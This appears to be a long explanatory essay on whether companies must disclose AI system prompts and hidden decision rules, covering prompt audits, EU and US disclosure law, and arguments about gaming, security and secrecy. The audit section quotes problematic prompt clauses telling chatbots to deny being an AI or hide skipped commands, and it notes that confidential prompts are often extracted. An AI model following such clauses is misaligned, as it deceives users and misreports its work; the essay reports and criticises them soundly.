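Knowing what prompts usually contain helps a company notice what it hasn't found. For *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann and colleagues analysed 1,309 prompts. They began by coding 41 of them by hand, mostly official releases, and grouped the 51 resulting codes into seven themes. A tool based on a language model then searched the whole collection for concepts, and the researchers sorted the 240 it produced into a final set of seven topics:

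- Role and identity: who the AI is, such as a tutor or a customer service representative.
- Capabilities and domain: what it can do and what specialist knowledge it has.
- Communication style: tone, structure and how to adapt to different users.
- Compliance, safety and security: harmful content, the law and protecting users.
- Deployment and operation: the tools, the date and other facts about the system.
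- Values and principles: objectivity, privacy and cultural considerations.
- Response quality: accuracy, relevance and thoroughness.

Of the 1,309 prompts, 1,107 were for chatbots with a single narrow purpose, such as teaching beginners German. Over 40% of the passages in these prompts were about role and identity, compared with over 25% in general-purpose prompts. Over 20% of the narrow prompts covered deployment and operation, compared with over 40% of the general-purpose ones. A shop's agent probably resembles the narrow chatbots, so its prompt may contain little detail about its tools. This is another reason to collect the tool definitions separately.

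The topics make a good checklist, and the researchers later used them in a survey of users. But you can't tell from a clause's topic whose interests it serves. The regulator ban, for example, would probably go under compliance, next to clauses that protect customers.

### The AISPA audit of 88 products

Lin and colleagues' July 2026 audit uses AISPA (Artificial Intelligence System Prompt Assurance) to sort clauses by whether they help or harm the user. AISPA has eight dimensions, and a clause can count as protective or problematic on each one that applies. These examples are paraphrased from real prompts.

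| Dimension | Protective clause | Problematic clause |
|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Never imply having a human body | Never admit to being an AI language model |
| Truthfulness | Never make things up | Skip a command that makes no sense and don't tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Work personal information into replies without explanation |
| Safety of actions | Never suggest harmful commands | Assume a command worked if the expected output is missing |
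| User agency | Do what the user asked and nothing more | Steer the conversation somewhere new without being asked |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Add no content limits for violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Address a distressed user's feelings and withhold risky information | Refuse emotional topics and offer no support |
| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Say anything, even if it is offensive |

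The prompts came from six GitHub collections, which contain both leaked prompts and ones that companies had disclosed. First, Claude Opus 4.6 read every prompt once for each dimension, with instructions to include anything that might be relevant. Six trained annotators then rejected proposals that the text didn't support and could add clauses the model had missed. Finally, three experts settled the labels together. They kept a problematic label only if all three agreed, because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation.

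The unanimity rule probably makes the count of problematic clauses too low. The experts set aside another 29 clauses, from 15 products, as grey areas. One of these clauses prohibited the model from ending a conversation or suggesting that it end.

Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective clause, but only 21 (23.9%) had protective clauses on all eight dimensions. Thirty-four (38.6%) had at least one problematic clause. The abstract gives a total of 3,249 instructions, whereas the final dataset has 1,818 separate clauses with 2,420 labels, 74 of them problematic. Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The larger number may include candidates that reviewers later rejected, but the product percentages come from the final dataset.

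"Problematic" covers a wide range. The most common kind, found in 18.2% of products, concerned user agency, often because a prompt told a coding assistant or autonomous agent to carry out its plan without asking first. Some users want that, and it is much less serious than telling a chatbot to deny being an AI, so 38.6% is a poor estimate of how many products deceive people.

From 2024 to the end of 2025, the average number of protective clauses per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, which Lin and colleagues attribute to growing attention to safeguards. But average prompt length grew faster, from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, so the number of protective clauses per thousand characters fell from roughly 1.7 to at most 1.3. The share of products with a problematic clause peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% in the third and rose to 29% in the fourth. Each period contains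 few products, so the final rise may mean little.

The sample can't show how common these clauses are across the market. Products with easily extracted prompts are more likely to be in it, and none of its categories covers shops or customer service. It also counts old versions separately, so the 37 general-purpose chatbots have only 13 distinct names, and several of the problematic clauses come from early versions of Grok.

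Authenticity is a smaller worry. Lin and colleagues found a copy of the same product's prompt in another collection for 50 of the 88. Only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%, partly because companies had changed their prompts between copies. For the 38 without a second copy, they relied on the collectors, who reported extracting a prompt in several separate chats to check that the model hadn't invented it.

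The figure of 23.9% also reflects only what companies wrote in their prompts, and users could be better or worse protected than it suggests. A prompt with no clause about unsafe requests may belong to a product whose developer trained the model to refuse them, or whose filter blocks them. Conversely, a model may fail to follow a protective clause in its prompt.

Anthropic ranked first among the companies, averaging 62.3 protective clauses and 0.1 problematic ones per product. A Claude model proposed most of the candidates, which may have helped Anthropic's ranking, although humans reviewed every label.

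Lin and colleagues want independent auditors to certify prompts confidentially before release, which would at least solve the sampling problem. But an auditor who read only the invented shop's system prompt would see two of its six clauses. The auditor would probably accept the refund window as core logic and flag the regulator ban, but would not learn about the fraud trigger or the price floor.

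## What the law requires to be disclosed

The EU's digital laws, US procurement rules and California's law on advanced AI impose disclosure duties in particular situations, such as when a platform removes a post, an app assigns work to couriers or a government agency buys a chatbot. None of them gives users a general right to read a system prompt. The invented shop's customers are therefore entitled to much less information than its list of policies contains.

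### Users and customers

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied in full since February 2024. Article 14 requires a company that carries or stores what users post to set out in its terms any restrictions on that content and to describe its moderation policies and tools, including automated ones. The terms must be in plain language and in a machine-readable format, which should help a customer's AI agent to read them. Article 27 requires a platform with a recommender system (software that selects or ranks what a user sees) to publish the system's main parameters, the reasons for their relative importance and any options for changing them.

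Article 17 also requires a company to notify a user when it removes her post, stops her payments or suspends her account for breaking its rules. The company must tell her which rule it relied on, why the rule applied and whether it used automated means. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, points out that this duty also covers demotion, where a platform leaves a post up but shows it to fewer people. A user may never notice a demotion unless the platform tells her.

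The exemptions are narrow. A company doesn't have to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, and small platforms don't have to explain their recommender systems. None of the three articles exempts rules that people might game, although EU legislators had included a similar exemption in a 2019 regulation. That regulation requires platforms to explain their rankings to the businesses that sell through them, but lets them withhold anything that would, with reasonable certainty, help someone harm consumers by manipulating search results. The European Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have to rely on the word "main" instead, since they can describe their main parameters without giving exact thresholds.

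A platform that moderates posts with a language model must therefore describe its rules and its use of automation, but it doesn't have to publish the prompt. All three duties concern what users post and see, so they don't help a camera buyer whose refund fails.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists the laws that normally apply to an AI customer service agent that pays refunds. One is Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which requires that customers be told they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. It doesn't entitle them to see the AI's instructions.

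The GDPR gives people a stronger right when software alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. They can then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied, and that a complex formula wouldn't be enough. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which would weigh the claim against the customer's right to an explanation. This is probably the closest EU law comes to making a company disclose a policy in force to the person it affects, because the company must explain what it did with that person's data, not only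 what it had written down.

### Workers managed by software

Couriers and drivers who work through an app have broader formal rights. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, covers software that monitors them or makes or supports decisions about their jobs, pay and accounts. Under Article 9, the platform must tell them which kinds of decision the software affects, which main parameters it uses and how much each counts. The platform must also give its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment.

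Suppose a delivery app offers fewer jobs to couriers who often turn them down. The platform would have to tell each courier that declining jobs counts against her, and how much it counts compared with, say, customer ratings.

How much detail people get, and when, depends on who they are:

- An applicant gets a concise account of the software used in recruitment before the process starts.
- A worker gets a concise written account by her first working day, before any change that affects her working conditions, and whenever she asks. She can also ask for the detailed version.
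- Workers' representatives get the detailed version before the platform starts using the software.
- Public authorities get the detailed version on request.

Article 11 covers individual decisions. A worker can ask for an explanation of any decision that the software made or supported, and can discuss it with a person who has the authority to deal with it. If the platform suspends her account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The article doesn't cover workers who count as business users under the 2019 regulation on rankings.

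Articles 9 to 11 contain no exemption for trade secrets or for rules that workers might exploit. As in the Digital Services Act, the wording limits what platforms must disclose, because "main parameters" and "grounds" don't amount to code or a full prompt. In a dispute, a court can order the platform to hand over confidential evidence, and must have effective ways to protect it. Fines for breaking the data-protection parts of these rules can reach the GDPR's ceiling of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

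Most of this isn't yet usable. All but four member states missed the December 2, 2026, deadline to write the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have carried out parts of the directive (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). A directive binds governments, so a courier in one of the other countries can't normally sue a private platform under the directive alone. She still has her rights under the GDPR and any older national law.

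Some older national laws require extensive disclosure. Since 2021, employers in Spain have had to tell works councils the "parameters, rules and instructions" behind algorithms that affect working conditions or access to jobs. This applies to all employers with a works council, not only delivery apps. "Instructions" could well include the relevant parts of a system prompt, though employers would have to disclose them only to the works council, not to the public.

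### Operators that buy or build on AI

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to come with instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, the circumstances in which it could cause harm, how people should oversee it and how to interpret its output. The "provider", which puts the system on the market, owes this duty to the "deployer", which uses it. A shop that builds its own agent may be both, in which case Article 13 gives it no new information.

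Article 13 contains no exemption for sensitive content, perhaps because it requires so little of that content to be disclosed. The provider must give the operator enough information to use the system properly, which needn't include the text of any prompt. If a hidden instruction made the system unreliable for some group of people, the provider would have to describe the unreliability but could probably leave out the instruction.

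Article 13's rules for high-risk systems will affect few shops. Nannini and colleagues class a customer service agent as high-risk only if it feeds into decisions about credit or insurance, though they always class an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk.

Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on July 27 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

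The shop already benefits from a less familiar duty in Article 53 of the AI Act. Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to give documentation to companies that build on those models. The documentation must include the acceptable use policy and enough information to understand what the model can and can't do, though developers may protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The list of required contents doesn't mention messages a developer adds to a conversation, such as the hidden prompt that gave GPT-5 the date.

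### Government buyers

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The budget office's director, Vought (2025), tells agencies what to ask for in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, a memorandum usually cited by its number, M-26-04.

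The memorandum has two thresholds. For every language model they buy, agencies must request at least four things: the acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad outputs. System prompts come only under the enhanced threshold, which an agency may apply if its planned use calls for more assurance. It can then ask about prompts that tell the model how to answer, especially where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. It can also ask what kinds of output the filters block and, if it bought through a reseller, whether the reseller added its own prompt or filter to the "prompt stack" that is so hard for the shop to see.

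The exemption is advice to agencies to avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose "sensitive technical data, such as specific model weights" (the numbers a model learns in training). Vought doesn't name system prompts as sensitive, and on the next page lists them as something to request. The president's order had already named the system prompt as one of the documents a vendor could disclose to show that it was open about ideological judgments.

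The neutrality principle bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them. A developer that gives its model a slanted instruction might therefore still satisfy the principle by publishing the instruction, at least if users could easily find it.

M-26-04 doesn't bind national security systems, and it will lapse in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. Agencies are turning it into contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause requiring contractors to provide, on request, enough information to "describe" the system prompts and safety policies that materially affect the model's behaviour. A good summary, rather than the full text, would arguably comply. The clause also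 requires advance written notice of changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect the outputs, which a one-off copy of the prompt wouldn't provide. The clause doesn't yet apply to the department's management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

### Regulators

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign have to show compliance some other way. For the most powerful models, signatories commit to sending the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, a report on each model. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how the developer intends the model to behave:

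1. the principles it should follow;
2. how it should rank different principles and instructions;
3. the topics on which it should refuse;
4. the system prompt.

The measure doesn't specify how detailed the description must be, or which prompt it covers when a model has several. In *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, Chan (2026) answers both questions by appealing to the report's purpose, which Chan takes to be helping the AI Office judge whether a developer's safety measures suit the risks. On this reading, the developer must include any detail that could significantly affect those risks. For instance, the instruction "Do not comply with requests for obtaining" a chemical weapon doesn't specify whether the model may give general facts about such weapons, so the developer should add that detail. OpenAI's Model Spec has more than 30 principles, and so hundreds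 of pairs that could conflict, but the developer would need to explain only the conflicts that matter for serious risks.

By the same reasoning, Chan concludes that the developer must send the prompts for all its own products that use the model. He notes that Grok 4's chat prompt included an instruction about political neutrality that was missing from the prompt xAI used for outside programmers. A regulator who had only one of these prompts would misjudge the other. His argument is persuasive, but it is one researcher's reading and doesn't bind the AI Office.

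Chan doesn't think the Code generally covers prompts written by other companies that build on a model, because the developer can't foresee them. The AI Office could therefore learn every instruction OpenAI gives ChatGPT without learning any that the camera shop writes.

The public does not receive the full report that signatories give the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only where the risks call for one, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. The AI Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2026.

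### The American rule against secret law

Under the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966, a federal agency must make public its statements of policy and any staff manuals or instructions that affect a member of the public. If it doesn't, it can't rely on them against someone who had no timely notice of them. The requirement addresses Fuller's complaint about the king's secret code.

The Supreme Court applied the idea in *NLRB v. Sears* (1975). A federal labour agency had written memos explaining why it was dropping some cases and pursuing others. The court ordered the agency to release the memos that closed a case, because they amounted to the agency's law, but let it withhold the memos about cases it still had to argue.

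Agencies often argue that publishing a rule would help people evade it. For about thirty years, some federal courts accepted this as a reason to withhold almost any internal manual, because they read an exemption for personnel rules too broadly. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011). An agency worried about evasion now usually has to rely on exemption 7(E), which covers only records compiled for law enforcement. Under that exemption, the agency can withhold guidelines for investigations or prosecutions if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law".

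The exemption also covers investigative techniques, and courts disagree about whether an agency must show a risk of circumvention for techniques as well as guidelines. The federal appeals court in New York decided in 2010 that it must do so only for guidelines. The court explained the difference with the example of a tax agency, where an order to prosecute only people who evade more than $100,000 would be a guideline, and advice to look hard at businesses that take only cash would be a technique. The appeals court in Washington requires a risk of circumvention for both, but the agency only has to explain logically how disclosure could create one.

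Even then, the agency can't withhold a whole manual because one page is sensitive. It must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the exempt material. It must also mark how much it has deleted and name the exemption, unless doing so would cause the harm the exemption is meant to prevent.

The Act doesn't apply to private companies. If an agency obtains a vendor's system prompt under M-26-04, a member of the public could request it from the agency, but the vendor would probably invoke a different exemption, the one for confidential commercial information. It is less clear whether the prompt of an agency's own public chatbot counts as an instruction to staff, though it would affect the public in much the same way.

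### What California lets developers remove

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies a similar approach to private companies. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. With each new model, all covered developers must publish a report that includes any general restrictions on the model's use. SB 53 doesn't require them to publish system prompts.

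Its rule on redaction would suit many other documents. A developer may remove material when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the full text for five years.

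SB 53 allows developers to redact text only on listed grounds, which don't include avoiding embarrassment. Readers also learn that something is missing, which users of WhatsApp's help pages didn't. But the developer decides what to redact, and SB 53 doesn't require it to automatically send the full text to anyone who could check that decision. The Digital Services Act is stricter on this point. A very large platform that removes sensitive material from its published risk and audit reports must send regulators the complete versions and its reasons for the removals.

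### The duties compared, and the shop's six clauses

| Who gets the information | Duty | What the company or agency may keep back | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform users | Digital Services Act: content restrictions, main recommender parameters, reasons for decisions | Reasons for removing deceptive bulk content; small platforms needn't explain recommenders | In force |
| People subject to fully automated decisions | GDPR: the procedure and principles applied | Trade secrets, if a regulator or court agrees | In force |
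| Platform workers and their representatives | Platform Work Directive: main parameters, their weight, grounds for suspension | No exemption for trade secrets in Articles 9 to 11 | Deadline passed; four countries met it |
| Operators using high-risk systems | AI Act, Article 13: instructions for use | No exemption in the article | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Companies building on a model | AI Act, Article 53: use policy, capabilities, limits | Trade secrets and confidential business information | In force for new models |
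| US federal agencies | M-26-04: use policy always, system prompts if the agency asks | Model weights and similar data, where practicable | Lapses December 2027 |
| EU AI Office | Code of Practice: intended behaviour and system prompts | Nothing specific to prompts; published summaries may omit sensitive parts | Voluntary |
| US public | Freedom of Information Act: agency policies and staff instructions | Law-enforcement guidelines that would help evasion, among other exemptions | In force |
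| Public, through California law | SB 53: safety framework, restrictions on use | Trade secrets, security and safety material, with a note of the removal | Took effect January 2026 |

If the second camera shop sells to customers in the EU and its agent makes no credit decisions, ordinary consumer and data-protection law matters more for its six clauses than any law written for AI.

EU law requires the shop to tell customers before they buy that they have a right to withdraw from the purchase, and to explain its time limit and conditions. If the shop doesn't, customers get an extra twelve months to withdraw. Publishing the 30-day refund window is therefore sensible, provided the shop also explains the legal right. The rule about cancelling whole orders is riskier because it appears only in a tool description that customers can't read. If the agent applies that rule to a customer who is using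 her right to withdraw, the shop has imposed a condition it never told her about, and the condition may be invalid even if disclosed.

No law in the table requires the shop to publish the $200 check. A person decides those refunds, so the GDPR's right to an explanation of automated decisions doesn't normally apply. The same goes for the fraud trigger, although the shop must state in its privacy notice that it uses customers' data to detect fraud. It needn't give the figure of three refunds in 60 days. If staff approved whatever the software suggested, a court could treat their decisions as automated, and the shop would then have to explain how it reached them.

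The shop has no duty to publish the regulator ban, but it would have trouble obeying the law while the ban is in force. Its privacy notice must tell customers that they can complain to a data-protection authority. If a customer asks the agent to delete her data and the shop refuses, the GDPR requires the shop to give her its reasons and tell her again that she can complain. An agent that followed the ban couldn't tell her this, so its refusal would be unlawful.

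The lens maker's $340 price floor can stay secret. But if the agent uses automated decision-making to set a personal price for each customer, the shop must tell the customer before she buys.

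## Deciding what to withhold

The law lets the second camera shop withhold most of its six clauses. Companies usually defend this by saying that disclosure would help people cheat, help attackers, let competitors copy them, expose someone's private data, or make them lose a negotiation. Any of these can be a good reason, but each applies only to certain clauses, and often to only one number within a clause, so "security" alone doesn't justify keeping a shop's whole system prompt confidential.

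### Gaming

Gaming means using knowledge of a rule to satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. Cofone and Strandburg exclude two kinds of behaviour that companies tend to count as gaming. The first is real improvement, as when a borrower learns that late payments count against her and starts paying on time. The second is correcting a mistake, as when a job applicant learns that software misreads her unusual CV and rewrites it.

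On their account, a disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four things are true:

1. The rule relies on an imperfect proxy, meaning a stand-in for what the company really wants to know.
2. The disclosure concerns something people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. The change makes them look more deserving without making them so.

The refund window is far from meeting the four conditions. A customer who learns that she has 30 days and returns the camera on day 29 has followed the rule. The fraud trigger meets all four. The shop wants to know who is lying about returns, but it counts refunds instead. An abuser who stops at three refunds only has to wait, and he can do that without becoming more honest.

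Better rules are usually harder to game. Cofone and Strandburg imagine a charity that wants committed staff. If it requires five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, it can safely publish the requirement, because few uncommitted people would do all that for a job. If it requires a single ten-hour stint, anyone can game the rule, but it would be a poor test of commitment even if it were secret. Their exception is a gang's hideout. Police who know the address can identify members very accurately by watching the door, until the gang finds out and moves. Some fraud signals are probably also accurate only while they are secret.

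A company that says it must withhold a rule to prevent gaming should therefore name the number or cue people could manipulate, explain how they would change it and how much effort or money that would take, and give the rule's current error rates, which are a good check on the company's sincerity. If the rule already passes many undeserving people, the company evidently tolerates that error, and its concern about a few more is hard to believe. If the rule passes few cheats but rejects many deserving people, the concern is more believable, but those deserving people also have the most to gain from knowing the rule. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable rule is sometimes the best available, because a better one would be too hard or expensive to design.

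### Security

The worry here is an attacker who wants to break something, rather than a customer who wants a better result. It is clearest for lists of the cues that a safety filter looks for. Anthropic's instructions let Claude explain the principle behind a child-safety refusal but not the cues that prompted it, which is about the right place to draw the line.

To justify withholding policy text, the company should be able to describe a specific attack that disclosing it would make easier, and explain why it can't fix the vulnerability instead. Cryptographers have long applied a similar standard. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The shop's gateway should likewise stay secure even if attackers know its policies.

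A system prompt is a poor place to keep secrets because outsiders often recover confidential prompts. Passwords and detection cues belong in software outside the model. If a company fixes this weakness by moving them there, it no longer has a reason to withhold the prompt.

### Trade secrets

If rivals could copy a decision rule for free, companies might stop paying to develop good ones. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument only where the developer faces real competition and couldn't recover its costs another way, such as by being first to market or through a contract that already pays for the development. New York City officials have defended the secrecy of their school-admissions lottery partly on trade-secret grounds, although the city isn't competing for sales when it assigns children to schools.

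Trade-secret law normally limits secrecy by letting rivals invent the same thing independently, or buy the product and take it apart. Neither method works well for decision rules, because each person sees only the decision about herself and the company holds the rest of the data. The secret may therefore last much longer than the original investment justifies.

A claim that a rule is too valuable to publish needs evidence of what the rule cost to develop, who would copy it, and whether it works. A rule that often produces mistakes isn't worth protecting, and publishing it might help someone else write a better one. Some prompts contain valuable know-how, such as carefully tested instructions for diagnosing a faulty lens. The shop can withhold those instructions and still publish a restriction like "cancel whole orders only", which no competitor needs to copy.

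### Other people's privacy

Disclosing a policy can reveal private information about other people. If the fraud team added a line to the prompt telling the agent to refuse refunds to a named man who once returned a box of stones, publishing that line would expose him. Similarly, if the fraud trigger counted every refund sent to one address, a customer who asked why her account was under review would learn about her flatmate's refunds.

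Of the reasons to withhold part of a policy, privacy is the easiest to check, because the company can point to the words that identify somebody. The company only needs to remove the name and can publish the rest. Privacy is also no reason to keep the line from the person it identifies, who has the best claim to know about it.

### Bargaining position

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that negotiates with suppliers' agents. To negotiate well, it needs its employer's price limits and stock levels, but it mustn't reveal them. Withholding the data from the agent would make it useless, so the paper proposes software that inspects each message before it leaves the company. This is difficult because a message can weaken the buyer's position without containing any figures, for example by hinting at a deadline. In test runs of the prototype, the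 software passed 83 messages unchanged, edited 45 and blocked none. The counts confirm that the mechanism runs but don't measure how many leaks it missed.

A company relying on this reason should show that there is a real negotiation and that the other side would use the information. The lens maker's $340 price floor qualifies, because a customer who knew it would offer $340. But this secrecy mostly moves money from the customer to the lens maker, whereas secrecy that prevents fraud can keep prices down for everyone. Keeping the floor secret seems fair mainly because the customer can keep her own maximum price secret too. This reason also doesn't justify lying about the floor, as the agent would be doing if it told her that $380 was the lowest price it could accept.

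### Announcing where the checks are

A company that publishes a rule still has to decide how much to tell people about how it enforces that rule. *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines that choice in a model where drivers know the speed limit and the police must decide whether to announce which roads they are watching.

Suppose speeding is worth $10 to every driver and the police can watch 20% of the roads.

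| Fine | Police keep the locations secret | Police announce the locations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | Expected fine is $20, so nobody speeds | Drivers slow down on the watched 20% of roads |
| $40 | Expected fine is $8, so everybody speeds | Drivers slow down on the watched 20% of roads |

Secrecy is clearly better when the fine is $100. If the fine is only $40, secret checks deter no one, while an announcement at least makes a fifth of the roads safer.

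More generally, let *g* be the gain from breaking the rule, *p* the share of cases checked and *F* the fine. Secret checks deter everyone if *pF* > *g*, and otherwise deter no one. Announced checks deter people only where the checks are, and only if *F* > *g*. Announcing is therefore better when *F* is between *g* and *g*/*p*, which here means between $10 and $50. Below $10, neither approach works. Above $50, secrecy is better because it deters people on every road.

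Lazear applied the idea to school tests. He concluded that teachers should tell pupils who find learning hard exactly what the test will cover, so that these pupils at least learn that much. By the same logic, pupils who learn easily will study the whole subject if they don't know which parts will come up.

*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a related explanation of why police sometimes announce short bursts of heavy enforcement. When there are too few officers to deter people all the time, concentrating them can be the best policy. Traffic data from the Belgian police supported several implications of the theory.

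All of this concerns disclosing how rules are enforced. It gives no reason to hide the rules themselves, because drivers who don't know the speed limit can't obey it, however heavily it is policed. At the camera shop, the rule is that customers mustn't claim refunds for goods they have kept. The fraud trigger and the $200 check determine where the shop looks for people who break that rule. The shop can publish the rule whether or not it discloses the checks.

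The model also includes only deterrence. A shop can't fine anyone, and it normally does no more than refuse the refund and close the account, so its hidden checks may not deter many people. But the checks also catch abusers, and they would catch fewer if the shop published the trigger, because abusers would stay below it.

### When hiding a rule makes decisions worse

Computer scientists call a similar problem strategic classification. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into groups, such as "approve" and "refuse", and people may change what they submit to get a better result. The standard model, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, assumes that everyone knows the rule. They chose that assumption partly because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from past decisions.

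Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people know only part of the rule. Their model is a game between a "Jury", such as a bank, and a "Contestant", who stands for the bank's loan applicants.

1. The bank chooses a rule, *f*. It expects applicants to adjust their figures, so it sets the bar higher than it otherwise would.
2. If the bank publishes *f*, each applicant finds the cheapest change that would get her approved, and makes it if approval is worth the cost.
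3. If the bank hides *f*, she studies some earlier applicants and their results, forms a guess, *f̂*, and adjusts her figures to suit the guess.
4. The bank applies *f* to whatever she submits.

The error, err, is the share of applicants whom the bank ends up judging wrongly. The "price of opacity" is the extra error that comes from hiding the rule:

price of opacity = err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

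If a bank makes more errors when applicants respond to their guess about its rule than when they respond to the real rule, it would decide better by publishing the rule.

In this model, an applicant who knows *f* will satisfy it if they have the means, so anyone refused under the open rule would also be refused if the rule were secret. Secrecy can therefore only turn approvals into refusals. Some of those refusals are correct because the applicant was a bad risk, but each correct refusal fixes a mistake the open rule would have made, so they can't outnumber those mistakes. Secrecy must then make decisions worse overall if it changes more than twice as many outcomes as the open rule gets wrong.

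For example, suppose the open rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the outcome for 12%. Those changes can correct at most the 5% who were misjudged, so at least 7% of applicants are newly misjudged, and the error rate rises from 5% to at least 7%.

Even a slightly wrong guess about the threshold can change many outcomes. Applicants make the smallest change they think will work, so they cluster just above their guess. If that guess is slightly too low, they all fail.

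Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of hiding the decision rule on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend to one another. Hiding the rule reduced accuracy by about nine percentage points when each simulated applicant could learn from only a few earlier cases, and by about four when each could learn from 4,096. Secrecy did the most harm to people with few contacts to learn from. Among qualified applicants who would have passed an open rule, the hidden rule refused roughly half of the poorly informed ones. One applicant would have got her loan with her original figures, but most of her contacts on the site had been refused, so she drew the wrong conclusion, changed her figures and was refused as well.

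The loan requests were real, but software simulated the applicants' responses. "Qualified" meant that Prosper had given the request a good credit grade, not that the borrower had repaid the loan. The result also depends heavily on the bank raising its bar because it expects everyone to adjust. Even good applicants then have to adjust to pass, and they can't do that well without knowing the rule. Most honest camera buyers never come near four refunds in 60 days, so hiding the fraud trigger harms them much less. Ghalme and colleagues also give a simulated case in which the price of opacity is negative, so openness isn't always better even in their model.

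Hiding a rule can do more damage if the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker that is still learning which rule to use, and people who respond to a weighted average of its past rules, much as students look at last year's admission cutoffs. People give each rule γ times the weight of the next more recent one, where γ is between 0 and 1. Under some conditions, hiding the current rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), compared with publishing it. If people have long memories and γ is 0.9, that is about ten times as many mistakes. Under other conditions, the factor is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same.

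These are worst cases, and a typical company would probably do better. In the model, a decision-maker that already had the right rule and never changed it would make no mistakes. But the result is a warning to a fraud team that changes its trigger every month without telling customers, because those who try to stay out of trouble will be following an old one.

### Publishing part of a rule

Most research on strategic classification assumed that people knew the rule exactly. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) considers a decision-maker that releases true but incomplete information, such as a short list of possible rules that includes the real one. Releasing this information can make decisions more accurate even though it helps people manipulate the decisions, because it may tell qualified people enough to pass without revealing enough for unqualified people to do the same. But working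 out how much to release can be computationally hard.

Suppose the shop says it reviews accounts after "somewhere between two and five" refunds in two months. An honest customer with three lenses to return loses nothing by sending them back together. An abuser who wants to be sure of avoiding review has to stop at one refund, though he could take three if he knew the real number.

The Platform Work Directive requires similar partial disclosure. In *When Disclosure Is Compulsory*, Wang and Fielbaum (2026) simulated its effects on a ride-hailing platform in Manhattan. Each of the 500 drivers was controlled by an AI agent told to maximise that driver's income. The platform could offer idle drivers money to move to another part of the city. In some runs, the agents knew nothing about how the platform chose its offers. In others, they received six plain-language paragraphs that covered the main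 factors, their relative importance and the effect of a driver's own behaviour, but contained no formulas or numbers.

The agents declined about 80% of the offers to move without the description and about 25% with it. Disclosure reduced the platform's profit by 3.7% when the platform sent drivers to places where it had just lost passengers, but left profit unchanged when it sent them to places where it forecast demand.

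The policy also affected drivers who didn't use an AI agent. In runs where only some drivers used one and the rest followed the platform's instructions, the AI-assisted drivers largely took fares from the others when the policy was based on lost passengers. Under the forecasting policy, they mostly served passengers the platform would otherwise have lost.

No human drivers took part, and the agents had no memory, so they couldn't learn to exploit the rules over several days. Still, given the difference between the two policies, a company that thinks disclosing a rule would be too damaging may be able to switch to one that is less damaging to disclose.

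### A sum for the fraud trigger

The camera shop could try to quantify its choice. Suppose 9,700 of its 10,000 customers are honest and 300 abuse refunds (all figures here are invented).

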